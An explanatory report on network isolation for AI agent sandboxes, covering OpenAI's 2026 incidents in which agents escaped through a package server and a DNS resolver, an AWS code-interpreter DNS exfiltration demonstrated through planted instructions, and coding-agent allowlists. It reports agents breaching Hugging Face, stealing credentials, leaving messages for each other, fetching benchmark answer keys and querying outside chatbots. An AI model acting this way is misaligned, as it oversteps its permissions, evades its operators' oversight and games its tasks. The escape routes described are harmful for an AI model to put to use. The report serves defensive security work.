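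The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

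A scheduled review would have come too late by then, but an alert on the server's traffic could have helped. A package server has no reason to contact a bug tracker. The server's stored contents were just as unusual. Wijk and colleagues examined a copy of one cache area that held about 20 million entries. Excluding the messages, they judged on first inspection that less than 5% looked like ordinary package use. The percentage is rough because a language model chose the sample, but even a crude comparison of the server's contents with its purpose would have shown that something was wrong.

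OpenAI puts more weight on monitoring the models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved these monitors with the incident in mind, so they may be less effective on different behaviour.

The alert that finally led to action came on 19 July. Over the next five hours, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services, took over the machine that hosted the package server and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They also created new connections between the public internet and part of the internal network. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day, linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July. Through the package server, agents could therefore reach the systems around it as well as the sites from which it fetched packages.

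Two weeks before OpenAI published the full sequence of events, GitLab described an escape that took about an hour. That may be accurate for the July test, but agents had first tried to escape through the server two months earlier. OpenAI therefore had enough time for a person to reconsider the exception, whereas an operator with only an hour must rely on automatic controls.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

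Agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that, according to OpenAI, no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Reasoning time may explain part of the difference. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part in the message board, and an agent with an unsolvable task has no natural stopping point. OpenAI had also given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy.

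Many of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. This is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Wijk and colleagues also explain that an agent that cannot exploit a program often looks for another version to download or for instructions, and the package server was the obvious place to try.

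The ExploitGym tasks were made impossible by the software being tested, not by the network policy. The two cases from May are better evidence about tasks that the policy made impossible, because the agents needed files on the internet and had no connection. There are only two, but they developed in the same way as the July events. The policy removed the legitimate route to the answer and left the agent with the same goal and reward. A persistent agent then turned to whatever it could still reach, which under a short allowlist meant the exceptions.

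Stricter rules can therefore make agents more likely to try to exploit the remaining exceptions if nobody also checks that the tasks can be completed under those rules. This is not a reason to grant whatever access a task seems to need. On 13 May another agent from the protein experiment needed the same file and did have internet access through the web cache. It failed to find the file in public sources, then searched Hugging Face with somebody else's exposed credential. Putting the file in the sandbox or withdrawing the task would have been better than widening the allowlist.

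An operator can find many such conflicts before training starts by running each task under the intended policy and comparing the refused connections with the task's instructions. Links to blocked sites in the instructions are easy to detect automatically, but it is harder to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited, which is why the benchmark contains impossible tasks. In the LessWrong discussion of the METR report, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argues that OpenAI and others should retire ExploitGym. That would discard the hundreds of tasks that do measure something. A narrower step would be to run the 198 unsolved tasks separately, with no package access and a smaller reasoning budget.

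OpenAI describes new training that rewards a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the training works, fewer agents will try to exploit exceptions in the network policy, but operators still have to assume that some will.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed the exception. On 20 July it began by denying all outbound traffic from its research containers. It blocked their access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment completely. It also deleted the private network links between the containers and the web cache. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

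The longer-term design in OpenAI's technical report restores some access. It limits outbound traffic to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. High-risk or untrusted workloads cannot access the internet, either directly or through another service. At most, they can use a service that supplies cached internet content for specific workflows. Other research workloads may ask this service to fetch live pages, with case-by-case approval.

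For the riskier workloads, OpenAI enforces these limits separately at the sandbox and in the cluster around it. Other controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach, and it plans to use its own models to test the boundaries continually.

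The ban on indirect access addresses the July failure most directly. A second layer would not have helped if it had also allowed the package server, because the agents used a permitted connection. A second layer is more useful against what happened on 19 July, when agents controlled machines outside their sandboxes and could have changed the rules there.

Two details will determine how well the new design works. One is whether high-risk workloads share the cached-content service's servers with workloads that need live pages. Fetching live pages requires an internet connection, so if the two groups share servers, the isolation of high-risk workloads depends on the service's software keeping the groups apart. OpenAI similarly relied on the package server's software for isolation. Giving high-risk workloads separate servers with no outside connection would avoid the problem.

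The other is the classification of workloads. The attempts in May came from tasks about a spreadsheet and a protein file, which few people would have labelled high-risk by subject. Classifying workloads by the model's ability would have caught them more reliably. OpenAI already uses ability as the criterion for monitoring, which it now requires for training and evaluation with tools whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the intrusion.

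### Narrowing a package server

An operator who needs a pull-through cache can still reduce what it exposes. GitLab recommends four ways to do so, and the sequence of events at OpenAI gives some indication of how much each would have helped.

GitLab would first block the routes that a package installer never uses, such as administration, configuration and credential renewal. This would have closed the known route to administrator rights on 26 June. But OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes on 5 and 6 July, and on 8 July agents regained internet access through the part of the server that fetches packages. An operator cannot block that part without giving up the pull-through function.

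The second recommendation is to limit the server's outbound connections to the registries it serves. This would have been the most effective of the four because it doesn't depend on the server's software being free of flaws. A firewall outside the server has to enforce the limit, since agents with administrator rights could change a setting inside it. The permitted registries would still be a risk. On 13 July agents had the server fetch a harmful package they had published on an outside storage service, then used it to take control of the server. Agents could deliver a similar package through any registry or code-hosting site where anyone can publish, and they could also send data out through that site if it accepts uploads from the server.

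GitLab also advises monitoring the server for anything other than short connections, small downloads and mostly successful requests. Large outgoing transfers, connections that stay open and repeated requests for packages that don't exist should raise an alert. Much of the activity at OpenAI would have stood out. But the alert of 27 June shows that monitoring isn't enough unless somebody also has the authority and a clear reason to stop the run.

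The last recommendation is that the operator should treat the server as though it faced the internet, with prompt security updates, separate credentials and as few functions as possible. Updates alone would not have been enough here, because agents found and used at least four flaws in the server before its maker knew about them, when no updates existed to fix them.

### Pull-through cache or offline mirror

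An offline mirror is disconnected before a sandbox uses it, so it lacks the connection that GitLab's second recommendation tries to limit. Agents may still find a flaw that makes the mirror send requests, but those requests cannot reach an outside site.

A mirror can also prevent agents from leaving messages for one another, because it can serve its packages from read-only storage. A pull-through cache can't be read-only, since it has to store new material when clients request it. The operator has to make the mirror read-only deliberately, because agents could still exchange messages through a disconnected server that accepts uploads.

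| Arrangement | Internet access through the server | Messages between sandboxes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-through cache with open outbound access | Potentially any site | Possible | Little upkeep, high exposure |
| Pull-through cache with GitLab's limits | Only the listed registries, if an outside firewall enforces the list | Possible if requests still create readable entries | Maintaining routes, destinations and alerts |
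| Offline mirror on read-only storage | None, if its host has no other way out | Not through stored files | Selecting, importing and updating packages |
| Packages in the sandbox's starting image | No server to use | No server to use | Rebuilding the image for each change |

The mirror's host needs the same isolation as the mirror. At OpenAI, agents took over both the package server and the machine it ran on. If a mirror's host had similar connections, agents would still have a route to the internet, though a longer one. A mirror also doesn't protect other exceptions, such as the web cache or the name lookups involved in OpenAI's September incident.

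The main drawback is that somebody has to know in advance which packages the agents will need. Different tasks may need different versions of the same package, each with its own dependencies. An evaluation with a fixed set of tasks is relatively easy to supply, and a fixed set of packages also makes its results easier to repeat. Training on thousands of varied programming tasks is much harder to supply because agents may reasonably choose libraries that nobody expected. Copying entire registries would avoid most of the selection, but it would need far more storage and the copy would immediately start to go out of date.

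Security updates also reach a mirror later, because it gets a corrected version only at the next import, while a pull-through cache can fetch it on the day of its release. This delay matters less for a sandbox that exists for an hour than for software that a company will deploy. The import also brings in any malicious package that the operator fails to notice, although it lets the operator check all packages in one place.

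An operator can reduce the work by using both kinds of server at different times. A trusted program first runs each task's known solution against a pull-through cache on a separate network, and the cache records every package the solution installs. The operator checks those packages and copies them to the offline mirror, which is the only server agents can reach. Agents that try a different approach may still request a missing package. The mirror should then return a clear message that the package is unavailable, and the task should allow the agent to report this and stop. Otherwise, the missing package creates another task that the agent cannot finish.

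## Name lookup as an exception: OpenAI's September 2026 incident and AWS's code interpreter

An offline mirror can supply packages, but a sandbox still has to find the mirror, usually by name, so nearly every sandbox keeps access to a DNS resolver. If that resolver answers for any name on the internet, the sandbox has a way out that bypasses the egress proxy. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used this route to question a public chatbot from a training environment that should have been offline.

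### Why operators rarely list the resolver

When a program in a sandbox looks up a name that the resolver hasn't stored, an ordinary resolver forwards the query to the domain owner's name servers and returns their answer. Anyone who registers a domain can run such servers. The program can therefore exchange information with an outside machine through the resolver, even if all the sandbox's other connections are blocked. Agents needed flaws in the package server to reach the internet through it, but this method works with a resolver that is operating normally.

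People seldom record this exception, partly because the container software or cluster gives each new sandbox a resolver address automatically, so nobody has to request it. People who write allowlists by domain also tend to think of name lookup as part of how the list works rather than as an entry on it. The resolver looks harmless because it usually has an internal address, and its traffic does not appear in the web proxy's log.

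Even a written rule can permit more than it appears to. For example, the DNS rule in Podala Narasimha's sample policy appears to allow internal traffic, but it actually allows DNS queries to any domain on the internet through the cluster's name server. A reviewer would be more likely to challenge the rule if it were described that way.

### The search task of 20 September

Before the September run, OpenAI had rebuilt its research environments in response to the July intrusion, work that it says caused great cost and delay. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* summarises the company's report on the incident. The agent had to use biographical details and clues from a blog post to identify the person who had published it. It had a search tool, and its web traffic went to an offline copy of the web.

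The search tool returned unrelated results. The agent then wrote code to query other search engines, which failed. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well agents find obscure information, and downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from the offline copy to look for the answer. This did not help either, but it shows that cutting off internet access is not enough to stop an agent from looking up answers. An operator who builds an offline web also has to keep benchmark material out of it.

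Next, the agent tested its network access. The web proxy blocked an attempt to contact a public chatbot over HTTPS, but the environment's resolver could reach the public internet, and the agent found a way to send questions to a chatbot through it. After some failed attempts, it asked for the capital of France and received the correct answer. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked about other ways to search the web or fetch pages from it. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of the same report, the agent never identified the person and told the user that it hadn't.

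The proxy worked as OpenAI had configured it, but it controlled only web requests. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the agent didn't break into anything and got its clues from a public post. The four questions about wider access are more worrying, because a useful answer to any of them might have given the agent access to much more than a chatbot.

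OpenAI also reported that the training reward "already correctly penalised this behaviour", whereas training before the July intrusion had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. A penalty changes the model only in later updates, so it cannot stop an agent mid-task, and by 20 September it had not removed the tendency. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

### The alert and the delayed stop

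In DonanımHaber's timeline, the agent received its first outside answer at 09:50, and monitoring raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. The Romanian news agency Mediafax puts the alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, perhaps because it counts from an earlier query.

The run should have stopped automatically, but Business Standard reports that it did not, that this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped, and that staff eventually ended it by hand. Detection was quick, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. Something similar had happened on 27 June, when on-call staff saw agents misusing the package server and advised that the run could continue. A written rule that any confirmed outside contact ends the run would have spared the reviewers this decision.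 An operator can test the rule by deliberately triggering an alert and checking that the run ends. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI has since begun testing its own process from alert to response.

The incident also undermined OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to run. According to Business Standard, the case assumed that the agent had no route to the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful escape. The open resolver made the first assumption false. Monitoring did catch the escape on 20 September, but it did not catch every similar case that OpenAI found when it looked back.

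Mediafax reports that other agents had also reached outside services through DNS, and that monitoring had rated some of these cases less severe than OpenAI expected. In some alerts, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had not got out of the sandbox. DonanımHaber adds that some agents had received a fixed reply that the outside service had closed down. Monitoring sometimes took this reply as evidence that the agent had no internet access, although a reply from an outside service proves that the route works.

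OpenAI had a separate detector for unusual DNS activity, but it did not cover this environment. The system did log the queries. Reviewing those logs before the incident, or running a single test lookup from inside the sandbox, could have shown that the first assumption was wrong.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator has verified the fixes. A safety case that relies on monitoring to catch network failures needs evidence that agents cannot evade the monitoring.

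### The pause and the connections that remained

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second pause in less than three months. The incident was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing new security measures in August.

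The pause ended on 1 October, as OpenAI announced on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, counted from the incident. Some of the work may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI's September report describes the wider pause as a later decision.

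Before restarting, OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and had teams of its own agents look for ways out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services. Some of these let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

The most important finding for other operators is that the testing agents gained limited internet access through connections OpenAI had deliberately kept. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had reduced its outside connections after July but retained some for metrics, logging and authentication, and the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". Like a resolver, these services support the machines rather than the task, so a list of what the task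 needs will omit them. Operators therefore also need a list of everything the platform itself contacts.

One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many programs, including Envoy, a common proxy. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An operator who installed every official update would still have had the flaw. Proxies and resolvers process data from the sandbox, so they need their own isolation.

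OpenAI says its testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that monitoring would detect. OpenAI is the only source for the result. In its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says large-scale testing by agents is now part of the safety cases for frontier training and evaluation.

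OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not specified what would meet that condition. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network and cloud perimeters that surround the cluster's virtual machines and sandboxes and cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

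Physical separation would be more secure. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objects that it would require research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. Network rules are far cheaper, but they work only if they are correct, and OpenAI attributes the September incident to a DNS misconfiguration.

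### AWS's "Sandbox" mode

Amazon's cloud division AWS sells a hosted sandbox, the Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, for code that agents write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes a Phantom Labs Research report of 16 March 2026, six months before the OpenAI incident. Phantom Labs found that names still resolved in the product's Sandbox mode, a network setting that restricted other outbound connections.

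The researchers hid instructions in a data file, and these influenced the code that an agent wrote to analyse the file. They then used only name lookups to send commands to the sandbox and retrieve files from Amazon's S3 storage service, including credentials and personal data. The environment reported throughout that its network access was disabled.

AWS concluded that the product was working as intended. It issued no patch but changed its documentation to say that Sandbox mode has limited external network access and allows DNS resolution.

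There is a good case for calling this a flaw anyway, because a customer who chooses a mode called "Sandbox" and sees that the network is disabled will reasonably conclude that data cannot leave. AWS clarified the documentation only after the researchers' report, so earlier customers could easily have relied on a protection they did not have.

The case for a documented limit is partly that some lookups have to work, because code in Sandbox mode could read files from S3 and programs normally find S3 by name. Customers who need stricter isolation can also now learn from the documentation that Sandbox mode does not provide it, and AWS offers VPC mode, in which the interpreter runs in a private network that the customer configures. But the need to find S3 justifies allowing lookups of Amazon's own names, not of every name on the internet.

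Calling the behavior a flaw seems more accurate for the period before March, while calling it a documented limit is reasonable for customers who have since read the new text. Either way, a customer should record name lookup as an exception of Sandbox mode and decide whether it is acceptable for the data involved. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, concluded more broadly that perimeter controls are inadequate for agents that run code. The demonstration doesn't quite support this, because a resolver that answered only for Amazon's names would have stopped it, and such a resolver is a perimeter control.

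Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo advises customers to move interpreters that handle critical data to VPC mode. The move alone does not close the path, because a private network on AWS normally comes with a resolver that answers queries for public names. The customer still has to add rules like those in the AWS sample design, which can make the resolver block unlisted domains.

Customers can also limit what an attacker can steal. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit can include full access to the customer's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets, and read access to everything in S3. The researchers could have retrieved very little with a role that could read only the file under analysis.

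### Restricting lookups

The safest option is to give the sandbox no resolver. This works for code that makes no network connections. It can also work for a sandbox behind an egress proxy, because most programs that use a proxy send it the host name and let it do the lookup. The proxy must then check the name against the allowlist before looking it up, or it will forward the same DNS queries that a resolver would have.

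Removing the resolver breaks programs that ignore proxy settings and services that find one another by name. The failure may not appear immediately. In December 2024, a cache upgrade left OpenAI's login system unable to look up names. According to OpenAI, user requests stalled for 30 seconds until the system fell back on a stored address, and by then many users had given up. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's report on another outage, in which stored records kept services running at first and then expired over about 20 minutes. A system can therefore pass a five-minute test without a resolver and still fail later, when its stored records expire.

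A sandbox that needs only a few names can look them up in a local hosts file, which pairs each name with a fixed address. This works well for an internal gateway or mirror whose address the operator controls, but poorly for public services, which change their addresses without notice and often give different addresses in different regions. The file also doesn't block other lookups. If the sandbox still has a resolver, any name missing from the file goes to that resolver.

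If addresses change too often for that, the operator can keep the resolver but restrict it to listed domains and record types, as OpenAI did after the September incident. DNS holds several types of record for a name, including addresses, mail servers and free text. Code that only opens web connections normally needs just the addresses, so the resolver can refuse the other types. Refusing them breaks mail delivery and some programs that discover services through special records.

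A strict resolver that answers only for listed domains may refuse a permitted site partway through the lookup, because many public names are aliases for names at a content delivery network that may not be on the list. In Kubernetes, programs often try a name with the cluster's suffix first. Some give up if the resolver refuses that version, but would continue after a reply that the name does not exist. Operators are better off listing exact names than whole domains, because an entry for a whole domain also covers any names that its owner lets customers create.

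Any of these restrictions can fail because of one wrong setting, so a second layer is useful. OpenAI now blocks this kind of access at two independent layers and says either would have prevented the September incident. In a typical cluster, a packet filter would stop the sandbox from contacting any resolver except the assigned one, and another firewall would limit where that resolver can send queries. A resolver that serves only internal names needs no internet connection.

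The second layer is difficult to add when other systems share the resolver, because they will also be unable to resolve public names. Running a separate resolver for sandboxes avoids this but adds another service to maintain.

### Testing from inside the sandbox

Configuration files and status messages cannot confirm these restrictions on their own, since the network of AWS's interpreter was shown as disabled while lookups were still leaving it. An operator has to attempt lookups from inside the sandbox, under the same user account as the agent. Owning a test domain helps, because the operator can then see whether a query reached its name server. The table assumes a sandbox with a restricted resolver and an egress proxy.

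| Test from inside the sandbox | Correct result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a listed name | Its address | A missing entry or an unlisted alias |
| Look up an unlisted name in the operator's test domain | No answer, and no query at the domain's name server | The resolver forwards unlisted names |
| Request a text record for a listed name | Refusal | The resolver filters names but not record types |
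| Send a lookup directly to a public resolver | Timeout | The packet filter allows port 53 to any address |
| Request the unlisted test name through the proxy | Refusal, and no query at the domain's name server | The proxy looks up names before checking its list |

With no resolver, every direct lookup should fail except for names in the hosts file.

In April 2026, a user of OpenAI's hosted command-line tool ran a simple version of such tests while investigating an outage. *Responses API Outage* (OpenAI Developer Community, 2026) reports that names did not resolve when the network was disabled or when a program bypassed the proxy, as expected in a sandbox without a working resolver. But an error inside the sandbox can't show whether a query left before the lookup failed. Only the name server's records can show that. OpenAI's monitoring similarly mistook unhelpful replies for proof of isolation.

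The tests have to run in every environment, because a control may cover most environments but miss one, as OpenAI's DNS detector did. They also need repeating after platform updates, which can restore a default resolver. To test the second layer, the operator can remove the resolver's restrictions in a test environment and look up the unlisted name again. The query should still not reach the domain's name server.

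## Ready-made allowlists in coding agents: packages, model APIs and telemetry

The platform already makes an exception for the resolver. Coding agents add many more, because their makers supply preset allowlists of permitted domains so that users don't have to work out what a build needs. A user can accept hundreds of these exceptions with one setting and never read them.

### Where each product starts

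Codex cloud runs coding tasks on OpenAI's machines. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run first with full internet access, but the agent then runs without it unless the user turns it on. The user can then choose an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies" or every domain. A separate setting limits requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

The web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs each session in a virtual machine hosted by Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed the default network level as "Trusted", which allowed access to a published list of domains. By November, Anthropic had replaced "Trusted" with "Limited". New environments start with the "Allow package managers" box under "Limited" ticked, which allows access to the default list of domains.

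Even at the strictest network level, "None", sessions can reach Anthropic's API and GitHub by separate paths and use any connectors the user has enabled. Connectors link the agent to outside tools through Anthropic's servers, so they extend what the sandbox can reach indirectly without appearing in its allowlist. Users can also now save an API key outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds it to requests for the hosts they name. Naming a host there usually opens it to every session in the environment, whatever the network level, until somebody deletes the key. An auditor who reads only the list of allowed domains will miss this access because the list doesn't include it.

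Once the developer switches on its sandbox, the local version of Claude Code instead asks whether to refuse each new domain, allow it once or allow it permanently, according to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation. In automatic mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and a classifier reviews them with the command. Permanent approvals accumulate, so each developer builds up a personal allowlist of domains that past tasks needed.

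When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. A developer who agrees lifts every network restriction on that command, even if it needed only one more domain. Administrators can disable this option.

Developers can combine the local sandbox with a development container (a container set up for programming), but this does not always improve security. On Linux, running the sandbox inside Docker may require a mode that Anthropic says "considerably weakens security" and reserves for cases where something else provides the isolation.

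Docker Sandboxes run coding agents in virtual machines on the user's computer. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets, and the user must choose one before the first sandbox runs. Open allows all outbound traffic. Balanced, which the menu highlights, denies by default and permits common development sites. Locked Down blocks everything, including the model vendor's API, so the agent can't work until the user adds an exception. Docker's *Default security posture* adds that sandboxes block UDP, including DNS, so code inside them can't query a resolver in the usual way.

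| Product | What the agent can reach at the start | Ready-made list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet | "Common dependencies", 71 entries |
| Claude Code on the web | The default list, GitHub, Anthropic's API and enabled connectors | 202 entries in July 2026 |
| Claude Code, local sandbox | Domains that the developer approves | Built up from approvals |
| Docker Sandboxes, local | Depends on the preset chosen | Balanced; a command prints the rules |

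Some products start with no network restrictions. Docker's hosted platform uses the Open policy by default, and according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, its cloud agents have internet access by default. An operator therefore can't assume that a vendor's local and hosted versions share a policy.

### What the lists contain

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their lists. Docker describes Balanced by category and leaves the full list to a command. Sorted by purpose, the published entries divide as follows:

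| Purpose | Claude Code on the web, July 2026 | Codex "Common dependencies" |
|---|---|---|
| Packages: languages, containers, Linux | 100 | 45 |
| Other development tools | 29 | 8 |
| Cloud platforms | 27 | 10 |
| Code hosts | 18 | 4 |
| Telemetry and error reporting | 12 | 0 |
| The model maker's own services | 5 | 0 |
| Downloads, fonts, schemas and other | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 202 | 71 |

Only about half the entries in Anthropic's July list concern packages, although the checkbox that now enables the default list is labelled "Allow package managers". In November, ticking it still allowed access to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and two monitoring services, which someone who only wants to install a Python library probably doesn't expect.

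The number of entries is a poor guide to which list is broader. Anthropic mostly lists individual hosts, such as registry-1.docker.io, while OpenAI lists whole domains, such as docker.io. An entry for docker.io is of little use unless it also covers the hosts beneath it, so OpenAI's list is probably not narrower, even though it is shorter. It also contains google.com, which includes Google's document and file storage if the entry covers subdomains.

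Fourteen of Anthropic's entries are wildcards, which cover every subdomain of a name. The broadest are \*.amazonaws.com and \*.googleapis.com, because Amazon and Google customers can store their own files at addresses under them. Docker warns that its defaults include broad wildcards and that \*.googleapis.com covers many services beyond AI, and it advises users to remove entries they don't need. According to Docker's *Policies*, a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it, so a user can keep a wildcard and block particular names under it, but can't block the wildcard and allow one name.

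Anthropic's July list contains 59 of OpenAI's 71 entries word for word. The two companies may have started from a common source or met the same requests from users. Kiro, another coding agent, offers a level also called "Common dependencies". Changing vendors may therefore change the set of hosts a sandbox can reach less than an operator would expect.

### Telemetry and error reporting

Telemetry is data that a program sends to its maker or operator about how it is running. Anthropic's July list had twelve telemetry entries: four for Statsig, three for Sentry, four for Datadog and one for Honeycomb. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, which covers a sandbox that can run Claude Code, the agent used Statsig to switch features on and off and Sentry to report errors.

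Telemetry exceptions mostly benefit the agent's maker. Error reports help the maker find faults, and users gain later if it fixes them, but the agent can finish its task without sending them. Some entries may serve customers instead. For example, the wildcards for Datadog's American and European domains would let a developer test a program that sends logs to Datadog. In either case, the exception serves something other than the agent's work, so a reviewer can ask who would notice if it were removed.

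One risk of these entries is that an error report may include file names or fragments of the material the agent was working on. NVIDIA's policy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API but passes connections to Statsig and Sentry through unread, so the proxy can't check what the reports contain. The policy does let only particular programs make these connections, which should stop an ordinary script from using them. The other risk is that monitoring companies receive many customers' data at the same domains, so an entry for Datadog doesn't restrict which customer's account the logs go to.

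By November, Anthropic had removed eight of the twelve entries from its list, including all those for Statsig and Sentry. Three Datadog entries and one Honeycomb entry remained. Claude Code may no longer have needed the removed entries, or it may have begun sending the same data by another route. To drop the remaining four, a user has to clear the package-manager box, which removes the whole default list, and then enter the needed registries by hand. In Docker Sandboxes, a user can block each host with a single deny rule.

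Operators can also collect telemetry themselves. Claude Code has an export that users configure through environment variables beginning with OTEL, short for the open standard OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry settings normally include the receiving server's address, so an organisation can send the data to a collector it runs. The operator still has to block reports to the vendor separately. The collector is also another internal service that the sandbox can reach, with the risks seen with OpenAI's package server.

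Companies can run Claude Code with models hosted by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and its model traffic then goes to that provider. But Anthropic says the tool for fetching web pages still contacts api.anthropic.com to check whether a domain is safe, unless the user turns the check off. Removing that address from the allowlist may therefore break the tool. If operators keep it, they retain an exception that is no longer needed for its original purpose, model traffic.

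### Model APIs: the domain and the account

If the agent's loop runs inside the sandbox, the policy has to let it call a model. Presets often allow more access than this requires. Docker's Balanced preset, for example, allows the APIs of AI providers in general, although a given agent may use only one.

Even a single provider's domain serves many customers, and the API key determines which account receives the data. A filter that checks only host names can't distinguish between accounts, which is how the Claude Cowork leak got past Anthropic's proxy.

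A gateway that holds the company's key can solve the problem if it both keeps that key out of the sandbox, where it could be stolen, and prevents any other key from reaching the provider. Docker's host-side proxy does the first. To do the second, a proxy must replace or reject whatever key the sandbox sends, as Hawk does with the authorisation header and Anthropic's revised proxy does for Cowork.

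An operator can check the second job by sending a model request from the sandbox with an invalid key. If the call succeeds, the gateway replaced the key. If the provider rejects the key as invalid, the sandbox's own key got through, and a valid key from another account would have too.

Docker's log shows whether a request went through the part of its proxy that can add keys or was intercepted in another way. Docker applies the allowlist to intercepted requests but can't add credentials to them. A program that supplies its own key can presumably use it to reach the provider by the second route, so the operator has to make sure that model calls can't go that way.

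The keys that users store for Claude Code on the web would not help here, because Anthropic's proxy never attaches them to requests for Anthropic's API or the main public package registries. They are meant for other services, such as a company's issue tracker, where the proxy attaches the key to requests so that it stays out of the session.

### Code hosts: one domain, any user's files

GitHub addresses name the account and repository in the path, after the domain, so a filter that reads only the domain cannot distinguish a company's own repository from one a stranger has just created. Docker warns that allowing github.com permits any content on it, including user uploads, and advises people to allow only domains they trust with their data. By that standard, few people should allow all of GitHub, yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's presets both include it, and Docker's own Balanced preset includes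 code hosts as a category.

Content that an agent reads can cause harm. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub issue containing instructions to run a script, which then sends the project's latest commit message to an outside site. The "Common dependencies" preset would have let the agent read the issue but blocked the leak, because the receiving site isn't on the allowlist. The preset would offer less protection if the script sent the data to a listed site that accepts uploads. Limiting requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS would help in that case, although it can break git downloads.

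Filters that don't decrypt traffic have a further weakness. The local Claude Code proxy decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to give a permitted name and reach a different host behind it, and recommends a decrypting proxy to anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

For its web version, Anthropic built a separate GitHub proxy that checks more than the domain. The proxy keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine and returns an error for API requests to any repository not attached to the session, even a public one. Like a gateway for a model API, it restricts which part of a shared service the sandbox can use.

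A session can still fetch single files from any public repository through raw.githubusercontent.com, which is on the default list and bypasses the GitHub proxy. The proxy has also become less strict about pushes, which widened the exception without adding an entry to any list. In July it accepted pushes only to the branch that the session was working on. By November it rejected deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but it no longer limited which branch a push could change. Anthropic told users to set that limit on GitHub instead.

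### What a 205-domain allowlist cost in practice

In *Permission Denied*, a team at Accomplish AI tested agents under an allowlist of this kind. The team took the entries in Anthropic's list and added three for OpenRouter, a service that relayed the model calls. It added no domains for particular tasks, so the list was not tailored to the test.

Twelve models attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, under three policies. Each model ran in an agent program that suited it, such as Claude Code for Claude models and Codex for OpenAI's. The first policy had no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third, the full policy, added the network allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and removed the remaining ways to gain privileges. Each model tried every task three times under each policy, for a total of 9,612 runs.

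The agents were not told about the policy and saw only ordinary errors when it blocked a connection. Before each run, automatic probes tried forbidden connections, attempted to bypass the proxy and confirmed that permitted connections worked. If a required probe failed, the team discarded the run and started a new sandbox. Many operators could copy this step, since it would catch a policy that the platform accepts but doesn't enforce.

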